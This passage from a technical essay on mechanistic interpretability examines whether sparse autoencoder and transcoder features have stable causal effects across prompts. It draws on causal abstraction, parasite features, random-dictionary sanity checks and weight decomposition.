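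The average can also change with the prompt set, even if the feature's effect on each prompt stays the same. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes GPT-2 features that each respond to one person's name. The prompts were like the earlier sentences about John and Mary. Removing a feature lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 logits when the feature's own name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. If we treat that small remainder as zero, the average effect depends entirely on how often the name is the answer:

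| Share of prompts where the feature's name is the answer | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.067 |
| 1% | 0.0067 |

A researcher who tested only the feature's own name would call the feature important, while one who tested a wide range of names might call it negligible, and both averages would be correct. Dupré's example has the same problem. If the protective condition became common enough, smoking would no longer cause cancer on average, although it would affect each person as before.

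An average effect therefore belongs to a feature on a particular set of prompts. To apply it to other prompts, we need a reason to think they resemble the first set in whatever makes the effect vary. Joshi and colleagues connect this to causal transportability, the study of when a causal result from one setting also holds in another.

### Only the whole combination

A cautious researcher might attribute an effect only to the whole combination of direction, strength, layer, position, prompt and output measure, and not to the feature itself. The earlier definition of an effect included all of these, and changing any of them can change the result.

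A short claim about a feature's effect can leave out which SAE was used and how the output was measured, and both can matter. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* recommends repeating ablation tests with another family of SAEs, even for the same model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the effect of a steering vector as a constant change in log odds per unit of strength, so on this account the change in probability varies with the prompt.

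Joshi and colleagues come close to this view when they ask researchers to state the exact quantity they are trying to estimate, the kinds of intervention they allow, and the alternative explanations their evidence cannot rule out. In their example, someone changes a layer's activations and the model refuses more often. This result supports a claim about refusal under the conditions tested, but it does not show that the layer contains the mechanism for refusal, or that the change would work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. But they also want findings to generalise, so they ask which assumptions would justify extending a result beyond the conditions tested.

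Single cases are easier to study in language models than in people. Nobody can observe the same person both smoking and not smoking for 40 years, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit, and the difference between the outputs is the edit's effect in that case. This makes the single-case view an attractive standard for reporting evidence.

The single-case view is much less useful for prediction. Some effects do carry over between contexts. In Pythia-70M, the effects of a feature in two different contexts had an average cosine of roughly 0.7. Taken literally, the single-case view is too pessimistic, because it implies that a record of a million combinations of feature and context would give no information about the next one. It also gives no reason to prefer a feature whose effects are related in a way we can understand to one whose effects are unrelated.

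### A rule from contexts to effects

Salt dissolves in water but not in oil. We usually treat solubility as a stable disposition of the salt, rather than only of the combination of salt and water, and describe the conditions under which the salt dissolves. A feature could similarly have a stable disposition to produce different effects in different contexts.

Take the earlier example of a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, here with invented numbers.

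| Token to be copied | Effect on "apple" | Effect on "car" | Effect on the token to be copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "apple" | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| "car" | 0 | +2 | +2 |

The two logit effects have a cosine of 0, but both raise the logit of the token to be copied by 2. To describe the effect this way, we need a function r(x) that takes a prompt x and returns the token the model should copy. We then measure the logit of r(x) instead of the logit of a fixed token.

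An effect can even reverse between contexts and still follow a regular rule. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task with two pairs of objects, where the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm first computes a variable for each pair, 1 if its objects match and 0 if they do not, and then answers "yes" if the two variables are equal.

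| First pair | Answer if the second variable is 0 | Answer if the second variable is 1 | Effect of raising it from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | No | Yes | Towards "yes" |
| No match | Yes | No | Towards "no" |

The second variable has no unanimous effect on the answer, because the direction of its effect depends on whether the first pair matches. If the first pair matches in half of the examples, the second variable's average effect is zero. Yet its role is the same in every example, because it represents whether the second pair matches, and the algorithm compares it with the first variable. Anyone who knows that rule can predict each effect exactly.

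Geiger and colleagues report that a neural network trained on this task implements the algorithm. The variables appear when the activations in a hidden layer are rotated, and do not correspond to separate neurons. The result shows that a learned direction can have such a role, but the network was trained for one task and the variables are not SAE features, so it does not show that SAE features often do.

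### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the theory that makes "implements the algorithm" precise. It compares a detailed system, such as a neural network, with a simpler causal model, such as the pair-matching algorithm. A translation τ turns each state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and a second map ω turns each intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

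τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention in a chosen set. In the example, suppose the network reads a pair of matching faces and a researcher changes its activations to the state that represents "no match". The network's answer should then be the one that the algorithm gives when its second variable is set to 0.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, define a feature as a variable in a causal model of this kind, which gives it two parts:

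v = f(x) and y = g(x, v)

A feature's value v = f(x) depends on the input x, and the output y = g(x, v) depends on both the input and the value. Changing v from v₀ to v₁ therefore has the effect g(x, v₁) − g(x, v₀), which may differ for every x even though g stays the same. So we can attribute g to the feature and each particular effect to the feature in a context.

For a copying feature, g might raise the logit of r(x) in proportion to v, but the right r(x) could be hard to find. In the TopK SAE that Hoang and colleagues studied, four of the five features selected for copying were also selected for Word Content, the labelling task. These features may therefore promote something broader than "the token to be copied", such as "the token that the prompt has associated with the current words", which would cover both tasks.

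A third possibility is that the features promote whatever the model already favours. Hoang and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so on their copying prompts the token the model favours most is also the token to be copied. Finding out which of the two the features promote would require prompts where these tokens differ. Hoang and colleagues did not test any of these rules.

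### Can a description make any effect look constant?

A critic could object that it is too easy to find a rule that describes a feature's effects across contexts. Suppose a feature raises "apple" after one prompt, "seven" after another and "Thursday" after a third. If we define r(x) as the token the feature raises after prompt x, the feature always raises r(x). We could write such a rule for any feature, because it only lists results, and we couldn't use it to predict the feature's effect after a new prompt.

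Causal abstraction has a more general version of this problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complex. In experiments on a task of choosing between two names, they found translations that made language models with random weights match the algorithm perfectly. They could also match the smallest Pythia models to it, although those models cannot do the task.

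One remedy is to choose the rule before measuring the effects, and then test it on new prompts. For the copying feature, the rule could be to find where the current words last appeared and take the token that came next. Anyone can apply this rule to a prompt without running the model. If steering then makes that token more likely on thousands of new prompts, the result is evidence about the feature, because nobody could have adjusted the rule to fit. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which translations to allow.

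Testing a very flexible description on new prompts may not be enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' complex translations also worked on unseen test examples. A powerful translation can learn to do the task itself and use the network only as a source of information about the input. It will then generalise well even if the network does nothing useful with that information.

The copying rule leaves much less room for this. The translations in that study also determined how to edit the activations, whereas here the edit is always αd and the rule only determines which logit to look at. As a control, one can add random directions of the same length, or steer a network with random weights. If the results fit the rule equally well, the regularity does not come from the feature.

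Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy, so there is no definite point at which a description becomes too complicated. But they found that the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler during training. A simple description that works is therefore better evidence than a complicated one.

### Simple descriptions can also mislead

*Parasite Features* shows that allowing only linear maps does not always limit the translation enough. Its main example is a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The model also has a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female, but no later component reads this neuron.

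Suppose the neuron has the value −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and a separate direction has the value −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man" is at (−3, −1) and "the woman" is at (3, −1). A researcher looks for a single feature along the diagonal between the two directions. Copying the diagonal component from "the woman" into "the man" adds (3, 3) and moves the activation to (0, 2). The second value is now positive, so the model writes "are" instead of "is".

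The unmodified model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". It appears to have a feature that makes verbs plural after female subjects only because the researcher's diagonal joins a direction that detects gender to a direction that controls number, a connection the model never makes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found such features in pretrained models for two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, by training linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

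Because an SAE feature's encoder and decoder weights differ, copying its activation from one prompt to another could in principle connect two unrelated things in a similar way. This is less likely with SAE training than with a search aimed at a chosen behaviour, because the decoder direction has to help reconstruct the model's activation whenever the feature is active. Even if copying the activation has the expected effect, one still has to check that the model uses the connection without the intervention, for example by changing the subject's gender in the prompt and seeing whether the verb changes.

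### How later components use a feature

Many philosophers similarly hold that correlating with something is not enough for an internal state to represent it, and that what the rest of the system does with the state also matters. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs normally cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. Correlation alone cannot determine whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dogs or horses in poor light" and is always right.

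Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Nicholas Shea each tried to solve this problem by appealing to the state's function. In these theories, what a state represents depends partly on how later parts of the system use it. If the state leads an animal to behave in ways that are appropriate when a dog is present, that is a reason to say it represents dogs.

Labeling an SAE feature takes evidence about its effects as well as the texts that activate it. Chalnev and colleagues found a feature that is active on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The feature responds only to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. The label "a year comes next" describes how the model uses the feature, and it makes the effect of steering much less surprising than the label "month", which describes what activates the feature.

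*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) separates two things that researchers call a "feature". The vehicle is the part of the model that carries information, such as a direction in the residual stream, and the content is what that part represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An intervention changes the vehicle, so two features with the same content can have different effects if different components use them as input.

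The same vehicle with the same content can also have different effects. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which someone can use to reliably find their way if they line it up with a compass, but which will reliably get them lost if they always hold it the wrong way round. A representation affects behaviour only together with the procedure that uses it and the context, so a variable effect doesn't prove that a feature lacks a definite meaning.

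Geiger and colleagues list three criteria for saying that a state represents something in a given task: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. The last criterion suggests a demanding test, in which a researcher sets a feature to a value that is false for the prompt and predicts the specific mistake the model should make. In the pair-matching task, suppose the second pair matches but the researcher sets its variable to "no match". A correct "yes" should then become "no" if the first pair matches, and a correct "no" should become "yes" if it does not. Confirming these predictions is better evidence for a rule than showing only that the intervention changes the answer.

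These accounts are harder to apply when different components use one direction for different purposes. The layer 8 feature for "primary" promotes that word through the output layer, but through later layers it promotes "school", which often follows "primary". One could describe the feature's role as representing that the current word is "primary" and treat the push towards repeating the word as a side effect, or one could say that the feature has two roles. The accounts do not determine which description is better, but either description has to predict both effects.

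### Stability comes in degrees

The philosopher James Woodward offers a way to connect the four views. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in at least some background conditions. One successful steering experiment is enough to meet this standard. In *Causation in Biology* (2010), he adds that a causal relation is more stable when it holds in a wider range of background conditions.

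On this view, an effect can hold in every context or in only one, and most features will fall somewhere in between. It is therefore useful to ask in which contexts a given description of the effect holds. The answer depends on the description as well as the feature. "Raises 'apple'" may hold only for prompts where the model has to copy "apple", while "raises the token to be copied" may hold for all copying prompts. Both descriptions may fail in a poem with nothing to copy.

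A description that holds in more contexts can be less useful. "Changes the output" is true in nearly every context, but a developer can predict almost nothing from it. "Raises the logit of the token to be copied by 2" is more informative, and one new copying prompt could show that it is wrong. Researchers can compare such descriptions by how much each one predicts and how often its predictions fail on prompts chosen in advance.

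Even a very stable rule belongs to a feature only within a particular model. If fine-tuning changes the heads that read a copying feature, adding the same direction on the same prompt may no longer promote the copied token. The rule describes the direction together with the weights that read it. A feature can have a stable rule across prompts because those weights are fixed while the model runs.

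## Would different units have more stable effects?

Some of the variation in a feature's effects may come from the SAE rather than the language model. An SAE is one way to divide an activation into parts, and its training doesn't depend on how later layers use those parts. If a feature combines two variables that the model uses separately, its effect will depend on which of them matters in the prompt, and units that separated them would remove that variation. But variation will remain under any choice of units if the model uses one variable in several ways.

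### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even in a very simple case, the parts that describe the activations compactly (features of the activations) can differ from the parts that later layers compute with (features of the model).

Suppose a model represents coloured shapes. Each activation is the sum of a colour direction, r for red or b for blue, and a shape direction, q for square or c for circle. All four directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Some later components read only the colour, and others read only the shape. A dictionary with four entries can rebuild every activation perfectly in two ways:

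| Dictionary | Entries | Active for a red square | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | r, b, q, c | 2 | 2 |
| Combined | r + q, r + c, b + q, b + c | 1 | 1.41 |

The last column scales every entry to length 1, as SAE training usually does. The combined dictionary is sparser by either measure, so an SAE will learn "red square" as one unit, although no later component treats it as one.

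This affects steering. Suppose one prompt asks for the object's colour and another asks for its shape:

| Direction added | Prompt about colour | Prompt about shape |
|---|---|---|
| r + q | Raises "red" | Raises "square" |
| r | Raises "red" | No effect |
| q | No effect | Raises "square" |

The two logit effects of the "red square" feature have a cosine of 0. The separate directions still affect the logits in only one of the prompts, but that effect always points the same way. So the dictionary caused the change in direction, and the model caused the rest of the variation.

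Sparsity can also favour separate features over combined ones. If k colours and k shapes are active at once, describing every pairing takes k² combined features but only 2k separate ones. When k = 3, that is 9 features rather than 6, so an SAE would learn the separate ones. But the count could favour the wrong dictionary here too. A second model could have a later neuron that responds only to red squares. "Red square" would then be a feature of that model, even though its activations could be exactly the same as the first model's at the layer where the SAE is trained.

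### Can interventions settle which features are real?

Researchers can find features that the model ignores by steering with a feature or removing it and checking whether the output changes. For example, if two inputs always lie on a curve but the model treats them as independent, an SAE may learn features for segments of the curve. Interventions could then show that the model does not use those features as such.

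Interventions are worse at distinguishing a feature of the model from something that merely overlaps with it. Adding r + q makes the model say "red" when asked about colour and "square" when asked about shape, which matches the label "red square". Someone would have to know what the correct unit would have done to find the fault.

"Red square" is arguably also a legitimate description at a different level of detail. The colour information is still there, since adding "red square" and "red circle" and subtracting "blue square" and "blue circle" leaves 2(r − b), a pure change of colour. This may be good enough if the aim is to learn which concepts a model represents. However, the same argument would justify using the model's raw neurons, because every direction is some combination of them. Knowing which features to combine requires information about the later layers, which the SAE lacked. For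 steering, a readable label doesn't help if the feature's effect changes from one prompt to the next.

### Are there always units to find?

The search for better units assumes that they exist. According to the strong feature hypothesis, everything a model computes with is a direction with one fixed meaning that a person could understand. Considerable evidence supports a weaker version, that models represent many concepts this way, but the strong version is doubtful.

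One problem is that a variable can have a clear role in a procedure but no clear meaning outside it. For instance, a program's loop counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Reading the texts that activate such a variable would reveal little, and its effect would depend on what the loop was doing.

A system can also act on knowledge that it doesn't represent explicitly. Suppose a chess program chooses a move because a search 200 moves deep found that it had a better expected result. The program presumably stores the choice in some variable, but it may have no variable that represents the reason. An SAE trained on such a system would still produce features, because a large enough dictionary can approximate almost any set of activations. Those features need not have stable effects, and improving the dictionary might not make their effects stable.

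### Trained and random dictionaries

If SAEs find the units a model uses, they should do much better than dictionaries of random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether SAEs recover known features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions appearing much more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

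They then trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions. Another let them move but kept their cosine similarity to their starting directions at 0.8 or higher. A third froze the encoder weights. To test causal effects, they used the editing task from RAVEL, the benchmark of facts about cities.

| BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
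|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Decoder entirely random | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Encoder entirely random | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs.

The second row is less surprising than it looks because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still change substantially. It can have a component of length 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to the starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the required cosine was 0.95, which allows a perpendicular component of 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68.

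The scores for the fully random parts are also weaker than they seem. The editing score averages how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that did nothing could score up to 0.5. The random decoder scored 0.05 above 0.5, and the trained SAE scored 0.22 above it. At layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test may not have produced any successful edits at that layer.

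The editing test also involves learning which of about 74,000 features to transfer, so it measures the combined effect of the selected features. A group of random directions might edit a fact well even if each direction has an erratic effect alone. Comparing the units themselves would require measuring how consistent each feature's effect is across contexts, in both trained and random dictionaries.

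Other comparisons suggest that trained directions are better than arbitrary ones. SAE features interact less within a prompt than rotated mixtures of them do. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) steers an astronomy model with directions from 15 dictionaries and with random directions of equal length. All 15 dictionaries steered better than the random directions, but 13 did worse than a simple difference between two averages. Changing only the random seed used in training changed the result by up to 18.4 percentage points. If the dictionaries had found the model's own units, the seed should have mattered much less.

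### Using information about the output

A natural remedy is to take the output into account when choosing features. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, score each feature in an existing SAE by

influence = activation × (rate at which the answer's score changes with that activation)

A feature's influence is a linear estimate of what ablating it would do. The test used reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly. Removing the ten features with the highest influence cut exact-match accuracy from 100% to 51%, while removing the ten most active features cut it only to 92%.

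They also took two questions about the same passage and replaced one's top features with the other's, to make the model give the other's answer. With ten features this worked 8.0% of the time, compared with 4.6% when they chose the features by activation. So the method is much better at finding features that matter to an answer than at finding ones that produce that answer when moved to another question. It computes influence for each question separately, and a feature can be influential on two questions while supporting different answers. Like selection by output score, it leaves the dictionary unchanged.

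Other methods change the training objective. An end-to-end SAE learns to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, the activation. Kaneko and colleagues train a dictionary to predict which features will be active at the next layer. In the earlier example, such methods could reveal that colour and shape have separate consequences. But a dictionary can predict the output accurately on each prompt without any feature having the same effect on all of them. The combined dictionary rebuilds every activation perfectly, so it also preserves every output. If the training still rewards sparsity, it can again produce a "red square" feature. Training directly for stable effects would require a term that penalises changes in the direction of J(h)d between contexts.

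### Transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so each feature has one direction that it reads and another that it writes. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends using transcoders instead of SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compared SAEs and transcoders on a model whose units they knew. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Most of the neurons they examined had a clear meaning. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and found the learned direction closest to each neuron's true output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.

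The transcoder had an advantage here because the MLP it was imitating had the same form as the transcoder, and ordinary MLPs do not. The result also concerns only a neuron's output. Even if the transcoder recovers the output direction perfectly, later layers may process it differently in different prompts.

In ordinary models, transcoders seem to match the underlying computation only in part. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Some transcoder features were near copies of single neurons, with similar input and output directions. In late layers, these features made up about half or more of all feature activity. They also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, while the other features agreed poorly with the MLP.

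A transcoder can therefore predict an MLP's output well on ordinary text and still incorrectly describe what happens when someone changes the input. Features that copy neurons are less prone to this error. Single neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but they responded to a wider mix of things at weaker activations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that only the neuron-like features reliably recur when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. Their counts support this for small dictionaries. With 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron-like. But with a million features, 22,000 recurred and only 10,500 of those were neuron-like, so the larger transcoders also repeatedly learned other structure.

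Transcoders also leave out part of the computation. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on some prompts, removing essentially all of the most active transcoder features did not change the model's output, probably because the reconstruction error carried some of the relevant information. A feature can then have a stable effect of nearly zero because the same information is also present elsewhere in the model.

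### Splitting features

If a feature has one effect in legal texts and another in recipes, a larger dictionary might replace it with two narrower features, each with a consistent effect. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one feature for every context would give each feature a single effect, and therefore an effect stability of 1, but it wouldn't help predict effects in a new context.

The number of features becomes impractical long before that limit. Three colours and three shapes need 6 features if each value has its own, or 9 if each combination does. Ten attributes with three possible values each need 30 or 59,049.

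Splitting can also make effects look more stable without changing how the model responds. Suppose a copying feature is split into two features, one active when the word to copy is "apple" and the other when it is "car", and both keep the old decoder direction. Researchers who ablate each feature only where it is active will now find a constant effect. But adding the "apple" feature when the word to copy is "car" will still promote "car", because later layers receive the same direction as before. A fair test of splitting therefore has to include steering with each narrower feature in contexts where it is inactive.

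Duan's switch to a larger SAE for Llama-3.1-8B is a rough version of this test, and effect stability stayed low. This does not suggest that a larger SAE solves the problem, but the evidence is weak because the groups of features were not matched between the two SAEs.

### Features with several dimensions

One can let a feature occupy a plane or a larger space instead of dividing it. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday then point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90, so adding the first step to "Thursday" would move it back towards "Wednesday". A rotation by a seventh of a turn moves every day to the next one, which adding a fixed direction cannot do.

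An ordinary SAE might cover such a circle with many features, each representing a short stretch of it. Each feature would be easy to label, but steering with it could have inconsistent effects. If the circle were treated as one unit, those effects would follow a simple rule, though the intervention would be more complicated because the vector to add depends on the current day.

The low-dimensional effects that Hoang and colleagues found are not evidence of such features, because their edit always followed one direction and only its effects varied. But they reach a similar practical conclusion, that steering operations such as copying may require a vector that adapts to the prompt.

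### Dividing the weights

The most thorough change is to divide the model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

Wx ≈ u₁(v₁·x) + u₂(v₂·x) + u₃(v₃·x) + …

Each piece of the weights reads one direction v and writes one direction u, so the unit includes the reader that an SAE feature leaves out. In the colour and shape example, a piece that reads colour and a piece that reads shape would be separate because their weights are separate. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can also be treated as a way of dividing weights, so the distinction from SAEs is not absolute.

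The decomposition is trained to need as few pieces as possible on each input. The other pieces must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. This rule is meant to exclude the extreme form of splitting, in which every text has its own piece that reproduces the model's output on that text alone. Leaving some of the other pieces switched on would then change the output.

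The rule seems to work in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. When the researchers made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

This comes closer than SAE training to constraining a piece's effects across contexts, because the piece should have no effect wherever it is unnecessary. But its effect may still vary where it is necessary. Some pairs of query and key pieces interact much more strongly at some distances between the two tokens than at others, so the same activations can affect attention differently. In some runs, a single piece also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of its input.

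Removing supposedly unnecessary pieces can also still change the model's output more than intended. The most damaging removal found in a 20-step search moved the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.83, and the one found in a 160-step search moved it by 25. Keeping only the necessary pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

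### Variation that remains

Even correct units can have effects that vary. In the earlier pair-matching task, the algorithm compares two variables, so the effect of raising one depends on the value of the other. These variables are the correct units by construction, so no improvement to the dictionary would make their effects constant.

One could split the two variables again, into four units, one for each combination of values. Each unit would then always favour the same answer. But ten such variables would have 1,024 combinations, and the description would no longer show that the algorithm compares anything. After the algorithm has made the comparison, a single variable for "equal" has a constant effect. Some variation may therefore disappear at a later layer, even with the same method of finding features.

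For a particular SAE feature, it is possible to look for the source of the variation. Suppose its direction is d = d₁ + d₂. For a small push,

J(h)d = J(h)d₁ + J(h)d₂

If a feature can be split into two parts that each have a consistent effect on new prompts, while their sum does not, the SAE has joined two units, as with "red square". If a search finds no such split, the model may be using one variable in several ways, or the search may have missed the right split.

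A model with known units allows a cleaner test. Korznikov and colleagues describe one neuron in their story model that responds to a character's hunger. Forcing it to a large negative value after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Repeating such edits for many neurons and prompts would show how stable effects are when the units are right, and so how much of the variation in other models better units might remove.
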